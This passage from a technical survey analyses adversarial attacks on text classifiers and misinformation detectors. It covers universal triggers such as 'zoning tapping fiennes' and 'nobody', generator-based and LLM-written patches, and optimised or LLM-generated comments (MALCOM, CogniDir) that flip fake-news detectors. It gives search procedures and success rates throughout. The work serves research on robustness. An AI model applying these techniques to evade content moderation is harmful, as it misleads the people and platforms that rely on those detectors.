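The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings, which is often wrong when they are far apart, so step 4 checks the shortlist on the classifier itself. Testing several candidates at each position, instead of just taking the top one, greatly improved the results.

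The search can also use beam search, which keeps several unfinished phrases at once. With a beam size of 5 and 20 candidates per position, it tries 100 phrases at each position and keeps the best five. This can keep a word that only becomes useful once a later word is in place. Beam search helped a lot in attacks on question-answering systems but made little or no difference for classifiers, so the sentiment attack used a beam size of one.

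### Triggers for sentiment and entailment

Wallace and colleagues tested sentiment triggers on sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The target was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. They excluded words on a standard list of sentiment words from the search, since otherwise it could return "amazing" for negative reviews.

The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers reduced accuracy more. In a test on positive reviews, accuracy was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger. Searches from different random starting phrases reached a similar loss, so a classifier has many effective triggers.

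The entailment experiments used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Adding the single word "nobody" in front of the hypothesis reduced one classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.15%, and it labelled 99.4% of them as contradictions. The accuracy of a third classifier, which the search had not used, fell from 90.9% to 0.5%.

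The thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) objects that entailment triggers of this kind change the meaning of the text, and that the classifier's new answer is therefore correct. For example, putting "nobody" in front of "a man is sleeping" at least suggests a denial.

The triggers reflect patterns in the training data. Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI hypotheses by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word $w$ occurs with a label $y$ than it would by chance:

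$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \ln \frac{P(w, y)}{P(w)\,P(y)}$$

The top word for "contradiction" was "nobody". An attacker could skip the gradient search and take words from this ranking. Three of its words, "no", "tv" and "naked", each reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%.

Contradiction pairs were much harder to attack, with average falls of only 8 to 19 percentage points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't repeat the words of every premise, so it can't exploit this tendency.

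### Making triggers sound natural

Readers easily notice a string like "zoning tapping fiennes". In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) therefore searched the output of a text generator instead of choosing words one at a time.

The generator turns a list of random numbers, the noise vector, into a short phrase. The attack puts the phrase in front of a batch of host texts and computes the gradient, which is how much the classifier's loss on the correct label would change with each number in the vector. It then adjusts the vector to raise that loss. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step that would normally block the gradient, so the attack computes it using a mathematical approximation of that step. The attack also keeps the vector within a fixed distance of its starting point, because the generator produces poor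 text when its input is too unusual.

The search takes 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points. It then scores each resulting phrase by adding the classifier's accuracy to 0.05 times the phrase's average loss per token under GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Phrases with lower scores rank higher. Against the sentiment classifier, the process took about two minutes on one graphics processor.

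Song and colleagues compared this with the word-by-word gradient search and with two searches that used no gradients. The gradient-free searches tried 256 random phrases from the generator, or 256 random strings of words, and kept the most damaging one. Without a trigger, the classifier was right on 89.0% of positive and 82.6% of negative SST reviews. The table gives its accuracy with each trigger, in percent:

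| Reviews | Words in trigger | Gradient search, word by word | Gradient search, generator | Best random word string | Best random generator phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 18.9 | 43.0 | 49.2 | 54.5 |
| Positive | 5 | 10.7 | 25.9 | 47.2 | 50.3 |
| Positive | 8 | 15.5 | 27.0 | 41.6 | 43.2 |
| Negative | 3 | 9.1 | 20.0 | 32.8 | 66.8 |
| Negative | 5 | 5.3 | 17.1 | 23.9 | 43.8 |
| Negative | 8 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 20.1 | 39.7 |

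The generator's triggers were more fluent but clearly less effective than those from the word-by-word search. With three words, they left accuracy 24 points higher on positive reviews and 11 points higher on negative ones. With eight words, the gaps were 11 and 6 points.

The attack seems to be weaker mostly because it uses only phrases that the generator can produce. Choosing the more fluent of these phrases barely weakened it further. Ranking them without the GPT-2 score would have lowered accuracy on positive reviews only from 27.0% to 26.8%, but raised the trigger's loss under GPT-2 from 6.85 to 8.80 per token. Among 256 candidate triggers for negative reviews, naturalness and attack strength were practically uncorrelated.

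The triggers also seemed less natural than real text to human raters, who nevertheless preferred them to the word-by-word triggers. "Combined energy efficiency", which reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 20.0%, is a normal phrase but has nothing to do with films. The strongest eight-word triggers, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" and "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", are ungrammatical.

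The last two columns of the table show how far trial and error gets without gradients. They report the most damaging of 256 attempts, selected by testing on the classifier, so they are not strictly control insertions. Gradients clearly helped on sentiment but were almost unnecessary on entailment pairs, where the best random three-word string already reduced accuracy from 89.8% to 0.4%. The near-zero accuracies on those pairs are therefore stronger evidence of the classifier's weakness than of the search's quality.

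A trigger can still carry sentiment when the search excludes a list of sentiment words. Song and colleagues used such a list in their experiments, but the word-by-word search returned "vividly riveting soar" for negative reviews, and many readers would take "riveting" as praise.

### Transfer between classifiers

An attacker without access to the target classifier can build a trigger on their own model and hope that it transfers. Song and colleagues found that triggers made on an LSTM reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones. Triggers made on BERT reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 41 and 25 points. Triggers also transferred between LSTMs trained on two different sets of film reviews, reducing accuracy by 18 to 34 points.

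One possible reason is that classifiers share parts. Many use word embeddings pretrained on a large body of text. Two popular sets, GloVe and FastText, give each word one fixed embedding, whereas BERT computes a new one for each context. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on top of all three and kept the embeddings fixed during training.

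They divided a trigger's success rate on a new classifier by the success rate of an attack made for that classifier, so a value of 1 means that the borrowed trigger works equally well. These are the values for triggers made on an LSTM and tried on a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words:

| LSTM's embeddings | FastText target, Yelp | GloVe target, Yelp | BERT target, Yelp | FastText target, SST | GloVe target, SST | BERT target, SST |
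|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| GloVe | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| BERT | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.16 |

On the Yelp reviews, each trigger worked best on the network that shared its embeddings. On SST, GloVe and FastText triggers were almost interchangeable, and the only large difference was between those two and BERT. Shared embeddings therefore help a trigger transfer, but it can transfer without them.

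High values in the table don't always mean a strong attack. The 1.16 in the last row corresponds to a success rate of only about a quarter, because the BERT-based network was hard to fool in the first place. The success rates also count every text outside the target class, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack, so they aren't directly comparable with rates based only on correctly classified texts.

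Li, Liu and colleagues also found that a single host text can be enough to build a trigger. Their attack makes ten slightly altered copies of the text's embeddings and combines their gradients. On SST, it usually matched the search that uses a full dataset, and 76% of its trigger words were the same. It failed completely or almost completely on several other classifiers, including some of the convolutional networks trained on Yelp.

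Many of the trigger words for LSTMs and convolutional networks were again artefacts of the training data. In one dataset of news articles, "quickinfo" occurred 1,813 times, always in business stories, and the search returned it as a trigger for "business". A network that used self-attention, the mechanism at the core of BERT, appeared less dependent on such words. The five SST words most closely tied to the target class had no effect on it. But when it used GloVe or FastText embeddings, optimised triggers fooled it on every SST review.

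### "Bad bad bad"

A universal trigger can work for an uninteresting reason: it may simply state the opinion that the attacker wants the classifier to report. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, provide a useful comparison because they didn't exclude sentiment words and also tried triggers that nobody had optimised. All the accuracies are for the SST development set:

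| How the trigger was chosen | For positive reviews | Accuracy | For negative reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | none | 0.91 | none | 0.89 |
| By hand | bad bad bad | 0.38 | positive positive | 0.47 |
| Frequent words in the target class | bad, much, characters | 0.38 | good, funny, comedy | 0.44 |
| Random search | pointless sooooo lifeless | 0.11 | captivates unforgettable sensual | 0.20 |
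| Gradient search | sucks lifeless lifeless | 0.09 | vividly thought-provoking captivating | 0.09 |

On positive reviews, the handwritten trigger "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy by almost two-thirds as much as the gradient search did. It is close to a control insertion, because the researchers tried at most two such phrases and kept the better one. The random search selected words by their effect on the classifier, so it is not a control despite its name. It used no gradients, but its result on positive reviews was within three points of the gradient search's.

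Arockiaraj and colleagues then tried to make the triggers more sensible. A part-of-speech filter allows only words that fit common three-word patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun. The search also subtracts a penalty for perplexity, measured with GPT-2, from the score that it tries to maximise:

$$\text{score} = \text{classifier loss} - 0.00005 \times \text{perplexity} + 5$$

The constant 5 is the same for every phrase, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A perplexity of 20,000 lowers a phrase's score by one point, but raising perplexity from 100 to 1,000 lowers the score by only 0.045. The penalty therefore removes extreme gibberish but has little effect on the choice between two readable phrases.

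With both additions and a beam size of 5, the search returned phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" for positive reviews and "wondrously radiant vitality" for negative ones. Accuracy fell to 0.04 on positive reviews and 0.12 on negative ones. Unlike in Song and colleagues' experiments, making the phrases fluent weakened the attack little or not at all, probably because the search allowed insults and praise. It is unclear whether a review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" is still positive.

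Unoptimised words also had large effects on entailment. Putting the handpicked word "spaghetti" in front of the hypothesis reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 0.91 to 0.20 but raised it on contradiction pairs from 0.80 to 0.90. Averaging accuracy over all the pairs would hide these opposite effects.

The paper appeared in May 2026, but its most recent references are from 2021. It doesn't name the classifier used in its experiments, and its code builds on the implementation that Wallace and colleagues released in 2019. Its controls help in interpreting that older work, but the accuracies it reports are not evidence about current systems.

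### Newer targets

More recent work targets language models that output a label, rather than purpose-built classifiers. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel-Softmax Relaxation* (2025), Soor and two co-authors attacked three small language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B, on tasks including sentiment, entailment and paraphrase detection. The attack places the phrase after the host text. During the search, each position in the phrase holds a weighted mixture of tokens. The method can adjust the weights smoothly before it settles on real tokens.

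The search also excludes label words from the suffix, so the suffix can't contain the desired answer. It compares the model's predictions with and without a host text to reduce the influence of any label the model tends to predict regardless of input. The suffixes reportedly transferred across tasks and model families, and *FlipJev* (2026) describes similar transfer for models that receive the question together with the document.

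## Patches a language model writes for one input

A universal trigger can't refer to anything specific in its host, so even a fluent one such as "combined energy efficiency" looks out of place in a film review. An input-specific patch is written for one host, so it can mention the host's subject and imitate its style. Liang and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, but later researchers used neural networks.

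### Comments that mislead fake-news detectors

Some fake-news detectors classify an article together with the comments below it, because readers' reactions help to distinguish false stories from true ones. In *MALCOM*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) trained a network to write comments that change such a detector's decision. In one example, a detector correctly labelled a story from *The Guardian* as real, but labelled it as fake after the attack added the comment "he's a conservative from a few months ago", which has no bearing on whether the story is true.

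The network writes a comment one word at a time, based on the article and a list of random numbers. Different random numbers produce different comments on the same article. Training minimises the sum of four losses, all with equal weight:

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + L_{\text{realism}} + L_{\text{topic}} + L_{\text{attack}}$$

- $L_{\text{imitation}}$ is high when the network gives a low probability to real comments from the training data.
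- $L_{\text{realism}}$ is high when a second network, trained alongside the first, can tell the generated comments from real ones.
- $L_{\text{topic}}$ is high when the generated comments differ too much from the articles' titles.
- $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the detector's cross-entropy loss on the label that the attacker wants.

The last term requires gradients from a detector, so an attacker without full access to the target has to train a substitute detector. Once the network is trained, it can write comments without querying the target. For each article, the attacker generates several comments and posts the one that best matches the article's topic.

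Le and colleagues tested MALCOM on articles from GossipCop, a fact-checking website, and on PHEME, a collection of rumours and true reports about nine news events. The detectors were not very accurate to begin with, at 61% to 78%. In the main test, the attacker wanted the label "real", and the article had no other comments. The table gives success rates in percent, first against the detector used in training and then as a range over five others:

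| Added comment | GossipCop, same detector | GossipCop, other detectors | PHEME, same detector | PHEME, other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Baseline" | 41.6 | 50–65 | 53.3 | 50–61 |
| Real comment from a related article | 49.7 | 67–80 | 78.4 | 64–82 |
| The same, plus a universal trigger | 92.9 | 72–82 | 95.1 | 73–78 |
| MALCOM | 98.1 | 88–96 | 96.6 | 76–89 |

The real comments are close to a control insertion. They come from articles on a similar subject that have the label the attacker wants, and nobody optimised them against the detector. They succeeded surprisingly often, especially on PHEME. On the other detectors, MALCOM beat them by 7 to 27 percentage points. Koren, Underwood and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, based an attack entirely on real user comments.

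The paper doesn't explain its "baseline" row. The row's values, around one half, suggest that the detectors often output "real" even without an effective attack. If so, a 98% success rate does not mean that the attack changed 98% of decisions. The effect of the optimisation is clearer when the attack term is removed from training. In that test by Le and colleagues, the network still wrote realistic comments, but its success rate on GossipCop fell from 98.1% to 43.4%, barely above the baseline.

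An article with no other comments is an easy target because the attacker's comment is the only one the detector receives. MALCOM still succeeded at least 80% of the time against the detector used in training when articles already had comments and the attacker added two for every five existing ones.

Paid volunteers recognised generated comments as machine-written 61% of the time, which Le and colleagues report is not significantly better than guessing. But the test had only 46 responses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 75%. The result therefore can't show that the comments pass as human.

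### From a purpose-built network to a general one

A large language model can already write, whereas MALCOM's network has to learn from the comments in each dataset. An attacker can also tell the language model in plain words what to write about. Srinivasan, Mahbub and Sadovnik (2024), in *Advancing NLP Security by Leveraging LLMs as Adversarial Engines*, proposed using such models to create text patches. In their outline, a language model writes candidate patches, receives feedback on how well they work, and improves them. The attacker could train the model further for this purpose or just give it suitable instructions.

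Srinivasan and colleagues expect these patches to fit their context, read like human writing, and work in many domains and on many classifiers. These are predictions, since the position paper includes no experiment. The researchers also mention two possible obstacles, which are the computing required and patches that are too specific to one classifier or dataset to work elsewhere. All three also worked with Roa on the attack on film reviews, which puts a simple version of their outline into practice.

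### Building a patch token by token

Roa and colleagues assume score access and no knowledge of the classifier's design or training data. The search starts with an empty patch and repeats four steps:

1. Give the patch so far to a language model, which returns a probability for every possible next token.
2. Shortlist the most probable tokens, for example the top 20.
3. Try each shortlisted token at the end of the patch, attach the patch to the end of the review, and query the classifier to compute its loss on the correct label.
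4. Keep the token that gives the highest loss.

The search stops when the patch reaches a fixed length, which was 50 tokens for the main experiments.

Suppose the review is positive and the patch so far is "The ending was". The language model's shortlist of plausible next words includes "great", "a" and "not". With these words added, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, so the losses are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.11. The search keeps "not" because it has the highest loss, and continues from "The ending was not".

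In the simplest version, which Roa and colleagues call naive, the language model writes the patch without the review as input. It often produced computer code, or repeated words of the opposite sentiment such as "perfect perfect perfect". Giving the model the review as context made the patches coherent and relevant, but they still tended to contradict the review. For an enthusiastic review of an old Errol Flynn film, the patch was a complaint about a lacklustre ending and an overlong running time.

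The paraphrasing version instructs a chat model to reword the review without changing its meaning. The search then works as before, choosing among tokens to which the model assigns high probability in such a paraphrase. If this works, the attacked text is the original review followed by a paraphrase of it. The reviews average 220 tokens, so a 50-token patch can usually paraphrase only part of one.

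### A fixed number of candidates or a probability threshold

Taking the top $k$ tokens in the middle of a word can leave the word incomplete or misspelled. Suppose the patch ends in "unnotice" and the language model gives "d" a probability of 0.97 and a space 0.006, with the rest spread over other tokens. The top five include the space even though it leaves the word incomplete, and the search will choose it if it raises the classifier's loss the most. Words such as "unnotice" and "sequal" got into the patches this way.

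Roa and colleagues therefore also tried a probability threshold, which allows up to 20 tokens, all above a minimum probability. With a threshold of 0.01, "d" would be the only candidate in this example. At the start of a sentence, where many words are plausible, the same threshold might allow all 20. Roa and colleagues chose thresholds by trial and error, mostly between 0.002 and 0.008. These thresholds are permissive, since at 0.005 the search may use a token with a probability of only about 1 in 200 under the language model.

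### Weighing the loss against fluency

The search so far keeps a single patch. The third version uses beam search instead and ranks the unfinished patches by a score that also takes fluency into account. The paper prints the score as

$$\text{score}(p) = \alpha L + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} -\ln P(p_i \mid p_1 \dots p_{i-1}, c)$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label, $T$ is the number of tokens in the patch, and $c$ is the context given to the language model. The attacker chooses $\alpha$, which sets how much the loss counts relative to fluency.

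The minus sign in front of the logarithm appears to be a mistake. With it, the second term is the average negative log-probability, which is larger for less probable text. A search that keeps the highest scores would then favour gibberish, whereas Roa and colleagues write that the score is meant to favour probable patches. Their results also fit the opposite sign, because raising $\alpha$ made the patches less fluent. The formula that matches their description is

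$$\text{score}(p) = \alpha L + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln P(p_i \mid p_1 \dots p_{i-1}, c)$$

Suppose that candidate A has a loss of 1.2 and a mean log-probability of −1, while candidate B has a loss of 2.0 and a mean log-probability of −3. B does more damage, but it is less fluent: the language model's perplexity is about 20 for B and 2.7 for A. The scores are:

| α | Score of A | Score of B | Search prefers |
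|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | A |
| 0.9 | 1.08 − 0.1 = 0.98 | 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 | B |

The preference changes at an $\alpha$ of about 0.71. With the sign as printed, B would win at every value of $\alpha$.

Both candidates in this example already change the decision. With two labels, the classifier is wrong when the probability of the correct label is below one half, which means a loss above $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The score keeps increasing with the loss past this threshold, so at $\alpha = 0.9$ the search accepts less fluent text to get a higher loss than the attacker needs. The search also continues to the full length even if the label has already changed. BAE and *AdvExpander* instead use similarity or perplexity to choose among the candidates that change the label.

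*Q-FAKER* (2025) has a similar setting for a related attack, which keeps the first half of a text and generates a new continuation. It removes original words, so the result is not a text patch. The attack combines the next-token probabilities of the language model GPT-2, $P_{\text{orig}}$, with those of a copy updated to produce adversarial text, $P_{\text{adv}}$:

$$P(w) \propto P_{\text{orig}}(w)^{1-\lambda} \cdot P_{\text{adv}}(w)^{\lambda}$$

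The logarithm of the product is a weighted sum similar to the score above, with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$. Suppose the original model gives one word a probability of 0.2 and another 0.001, while the adversarial copy gives them 0.01 and 0.05. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the attack is about six times as likely to pick the first word, but at $\lambda = 0.97$ it is four times as likely to pick the second. *Q-FAKER* uses 0.97 throughout, so the original model has little influence on the choice.

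### The number of queries

With 20 candidates for each of 50 tokens, one patch takes

$$20 \times 50 = 1{,}000$$

evaluations of the classifier, not counting beams. A shortlist of five reduces this to 250. A beam search that keeps five patches would need up to about 5,000, because it has to test candidates for each of them. A threshold saves queries whenever only one token passes, since there is then nothing to choose between.

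This is a tiny fraction of the $20^{50}$ possible sequences, but it may still be too many for an attacker who has to use a public service. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld note in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* that attacks on sentiment classifiers often require many queries. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion set realistic query limits in simulated content moderation, though their attack rephrases the host text instead of adding to it. MALCOM avoids querying the target by doing all its optimisation in advance on another detector.

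### Results on film reviews

Roa and colleagues attacked a version of DistilBERT, a smaller model based on BERT, that had been trained on IMDB film reviews. They used 500 positive and 500 negative reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. They measured the perplexity of the successful patches with the smallest version of GPT-2. They also ran the patches through VADER, a rule-based sentiment tool, and counted a patch as preserving the sentiment if VADER rated it neutral or gave it the same sentiment as the review.

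The table shows the main variants without beam search. Each cell gives the figure for positive reviews and then for negative ones:

| Version and language model | Candidates | Success rate (%) | Sentiment preserved (%) | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, Llama 2 7B | top 5 | 11.4 / 21.6 | 75.4 / 10.2 | 454 / 113 |
| Naive, Llama 2 7B | top 20 | 73.8 / 75.8 | 49.3 / 5.8 | 14,788 / 1,151 |
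| Naive with review as context, Llama 2 7B | top 5 | 30.8 / 54.8 | 36.4 / 3.7 | 128 / 58 |
| Naive with review as context, Llama 2 7B | top 20 | 89.0 / 92.0 | 23.6 / 0.7 | 3,073,529 / 530,147 |
| Paraphrasing, Neural Chat 7B | top 5 | 27.2 / 35.0 | 61.8 / 18.9 | 830 / 282 |
| Paraphrasing, Neural Chat 7B | top 20 | 79.6 / 85.2 | 45.5 / 2.3 | 1,501 / 407 |
| Paraphrasing, Neural Chat 7B | threshold 0.005 | 16.2 / 45.4 | 44.4 / 13.7 | 294 / 187 |
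| Paraphrasing, Neural Chat 7B | threshold 0.003 | 23.8 / 56.2 | 42.9 / 10.3 | 447 / 230 |
| Paraphrasing, Llama 2 Chat 13B | threshold 0.0005 | 28.2 / 48.6 | 39.7 / 5.3 | 547 / 170 |
| Paraphrasing, Mistral Instruct 7B | threshold 0.002 | 48.2 / 68.4 | 39.4 / 4.7 | 3,621 / 183 |

Every version succeeded more often with more candidate tokens, but fluency and sentiment preservation fell. For Neural Chat, increasing the shortlist from 5 to 20 tokens raised the success rate on positive reviews from 27.2% to 79.6% but nearly doubled perplexity. Longer patches also succeeded more often.

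On negative reviews, a threshold of 0.005 did better than a fixed shortlist of the top five candidates, with a higher success rate (45.4% against 35.0%) and lower perplexity (187 against 282). This is probably because the threshold allows many candidates when the language model has many plausible options, but few when a word needs finishing. On positive reviews, the threshold produced more fluent text but succeeded less often.

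Negative reviews were easier to attack in every variant, but their patches preserved the sentiment much less often. With the paraphrasing version, VADER rated at least 80% of the successful patches for negative reviews as positive, which means many of them may have supplied real evidence for the new label. Roa and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that language models may be more likely to write positive words or that the classifier may be better at recognising negative reviews than positive ones.

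When Roa and colleagues gave the classifier successful patches without the reviews, it assigned the original review's label to less than 2% of them in nearly all cases. They note that this is expected, because the search selected each patch to mislead that same classifier.

VADER's figures are also biased towards gibberish. The naive version with five candidates has the highest percentage in the table, 75.4%, but many of its patches were computer code. Code expresses no opinion about a film, so a sentiment tool is likely to rate it neutral, and a neutral patch counts as preserving the sentiment. A high percentage is therefore useful to the attacker only if the patches are also readable.

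### What the perplexity figures can show

Some of the averages in the table don't describe a typical patch. With a threshold of 0.008, Mistral wrote successful patches for 66 positive reviews, and the average perplexity of those patches was 54,537. One patch with a perplexity of 3.6 million could produce that average even if all the others were perfectly predictable. Medians would have been more informative. The averages also include only successful patches, so each variant's figure covers a different set of reviews.

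The model that measures perplexity is also different from the one that writes the patch. At a threshold of 0.005, the model that writes the patch gives every token it chooses a probability of at least 0.005, so the patch's perplexity under that model can't exceed 200. But under GPT-2, Neural Chat's patches for positive reviews had an average perplexity of 294. GPT-2 is older and much smaller, and if its input is the patch without the review, it has no context that makes names such as Errol Flynn likely. A patch that continues the review naturally can therefore have a high perplexity when measured alone.

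### The choice of language model

With all three chat models at a threshold of 0.005, Llama 2's patches succeeded on 4.0% of positive and 16.8% of negative reviews, compared with 16.2% and 45.4% for Neural Chat and 19.6% and 53.2% for Mistral. Llama 2's lower rates could be due to the threshold, which leaves the search fewer tokens to choose from if the model concentrates its probability on a few. With its threshold lowered to 0.0005, Llama 2 came close to Neural Chat's results at 0.003 on both success rate and perplexity.

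Roa and colleagues chose Neural Chat for the beam search partly by reading the patches. Neural Chat tended to use complete words and keep the original sentiment, whereas Llama 2 was more likely to leave words unfinished. Mistral wrote good patches but often began by acknowledging the instruction. Llama 2 did this too, but in nearly the same words each time, which made the acknowledgement easier to separate from the patch.

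The paper gives the same pair of success rates, 13.2% and 37.8%, for Llama 2 at a threshold of 0.001 and for Mistral at 0.008. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, and it is another reason to give little weight to small differences between the models.

### A fluent patch and a garbled one

Neural Chat used the paraphrasing version to write two patches for the positive Errol Flynn review, one with a threshold and one with the top-$k$ shortlist. Both made the classifier label the review as negative. The threshold patch includes the claim that the film "shouldn't just be categorized under a mere sport flick" and praise for its ending. It is a little stiff, but readable and clearly positive. The top-$k$ patch is harder to read. It includes the phrase "its climactericc last minutes makeWarding Boundstandout too", in which the actor Ward Bond's name has merged with the words around it.

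The readable patch is more interesting because it added more praise and still changed the classifier's answer. The words "shouldn't" and "mere" are more common in complaints and may have contributed, but nobody tested which words caused the change.

The beam search adds direct control over how much fluency counts, through $\alpha$. In one example, the host is a negative review that compares a remake to an Elvis impersonator. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the patch begins "Poor quality!" and the attack fails. At 0.7, it begins "It's not great!", which means roughly the same but contains a positive word, and the attack succeeds. At 1.0, where fluency no longer counts, the attack also succeeds, but the patch keeps repeating "compelling strong".

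On the IMDB reviews, raising $\alpha$ increased both the success rate and perplexity. At $\alpha = 1$ the score depends only on the loss, as in the earlier versions, but the beam search succeeded much more often than they did, so keeping several unfinished patches helps in itself. The share of patches that preserved the sentiment according to VADER fell as $\alpha$ increased, then rose at high values, where the patches were close to gibberish.

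### Weaker results on short reviews

Roa and colleagues also tried the beam search on a DistilBERT classifier trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which average only 27 tokens. They limited the patch to 10 tokens and used Neural Chat with a threshold of 0.005. As before, each cell gives positive and then negative reviews:

| α | Success rate (%) | Sentiment preserved (%) | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
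| 0.9 | 8.0 / 20.4 | 60.0 / 23.5 | 723 / 386 |
| 0.95 | 8.2 / 20.6 | 58.5 / 24.3 | 731 / 396 |
| 1.0 | 17.6 / 41.4 | 72.7 / 31.9 | 1,020 / 660 |

The results at $\alpha = 0.9$ and $0.95$ differed by only one successful attack in each class. Setting $\alpha = 1$, which removes fluency from the score, roughly doubled the success rate.

Roa and colleagues attribute the lower success rates partly to the shorter patch, which gives the search fewer steps to raise the loss. They also reused the IMDB settings unchanged. The patch is larger relative to its host text here (about 10 tokens to 27) than in the IMDB experiments (50 to 220), so relative size doesn't explain a patch's success. But the two experiments differ in dataset, classifier, and length, so they can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

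### What the experiments did not test

Roa and colleagues always placed the patch after the review, and they leave other positions, other tasks and better prompts to future work. They attacked only two DistilBERT sentiment classifiers. They did not run an existing attack such as TextFooler or BAE on the same reviews, so there is no direct evidence that a language model's patch is more effective or more fluent than the alternatives. They inspected patches themselves but did not ask other people to rate them or classify the attacked reviews.

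The study also has no control insertion. An easy control would be to have the same chat model write a 50-token paraphrase of each review without consulting the classifier, and count how often the label changes. In the weakest result, Llama 2 at a threshold of 0.005 changed the label for only 4.0% of positive and 16.8% of negative reviews, even with the search choosing among its tokens. An unselected paraphrase from the same model would probably change fewer. The high success rates therefore seem to depend on the search and on freedom to use improbable words, but the control would test this more reliably than a comparison between thresholds.

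### Newer comment attacks

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the film-review experiment. The most similar later studies again use comments on news articles, but generate them with general language models instead of a purpose-built network like MALCOM's.

*CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2025) generates comments with Mistral 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen 32B. It prompts the model to identify the article's key points, choose a misleading direction and then write a comment in the voice of an ordinary user. Each comment distorts facts, confuses the logic or manipulates emotions. Unlike MALCOM or the film-review attack, this procedure doesn't use a detector's gradients or scores to choose the words.

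The comments still did considerable damage. Tong and colleagues measured performance on Weibo16, a Chinese dataset, using F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of cases it catches. F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.73 for dEFEND, one of the detectors that MALCOM attacked, and from 0.90 to 0.37 for Dual-CAN, another detector. For Qwen2.5-32B, a language model used directly as a detector, it fell from 0.83 to 0.28. A persuasive comment can therefore lower a detector's performance without any search against that detector. The Weibo16 test set has only 182 articles, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain.

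Emotional comments were the most effective, with an average success rate of 28%, compared with 24% for logical confusion and 21% for distorted facts. These figures overstate the effect of the comments. The reported success rate was 14.5% with no malicious comments and 28.7% with three, so it probably includes articles that the detector would have misclassified anyway.

Ahmed and Spezzano (2026), in *A New Attack Surface*, use SHAP, a method for explaining a model's predictions, to calculate how much each token contributes to a detector's verdict of "fake" or "real". They then prompt a language model to write a plausible comment that contains the most influential tokens. Liang and colleagues did much the same by hand in 2017. Ahmed and Spezzano report higher success rates than existing comment attacks, including MALCOM, on detectors such as dEFEND and RoBERTa.

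## Whether the added text changes the correct label

An attack success rate counts every changed label as a classifier error. This is reasonable when the added text is irrelevant to the correct label, such as a remark about the weather. But many of the patches described so far are relevant. If someone puts "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of a positive review and the classifier labels the combined text negative, that label may be correct.

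### The argument that some changed labels are correct

The objection has three premises:

1. A changed label is an error only if the original label is still correct for the text that the classifier received.
2. The classifier received the host and the patch as one text, and its task is to label that text.
3. Some patches express the opposite opinion, or assert the opposite fact, strongly enough to change the correct label of the whole.

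With such a patch, the new label may be correct, and the success rate counts a right answer as an error.

Premise 1 is the label-preservation condition. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, states that an attack must not change the "should-be" output, and that few of the attacks it reviewed took this into account.

An edit can preserve a text's meaning without preserving its correct label, or the reverse. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. A patch about the weather adds meaning without changing the label.

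Premise 3 is empirical, and whether it holds depends on the patch. Premise 2 is the one people can reasonably reject. A shop that collects customer reviews wants to know what its customers think. If a seller appends praise to a customer's complaint, the customer is still unhappy, so the label should follow the view of the host's author. The same goes for the fake-news detectors that MALCOM attacked. Their labels concern the article, and a comment posted under it can't change whether the article is true.

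If the correct label is the one that reflects the host author's view, identical texts can have different correct labels. A customer who changed her mind might write a complaint followed by praise, and her text could match, word for word, a complaint to which the seller added the praise. A classifier that sees only the text must give both the same label, so it can't be right about both authors. When the host author's view matters, the operator has to track who wrote which part and either give the classifier only the host text or mark the boundary between the host and the insertion.

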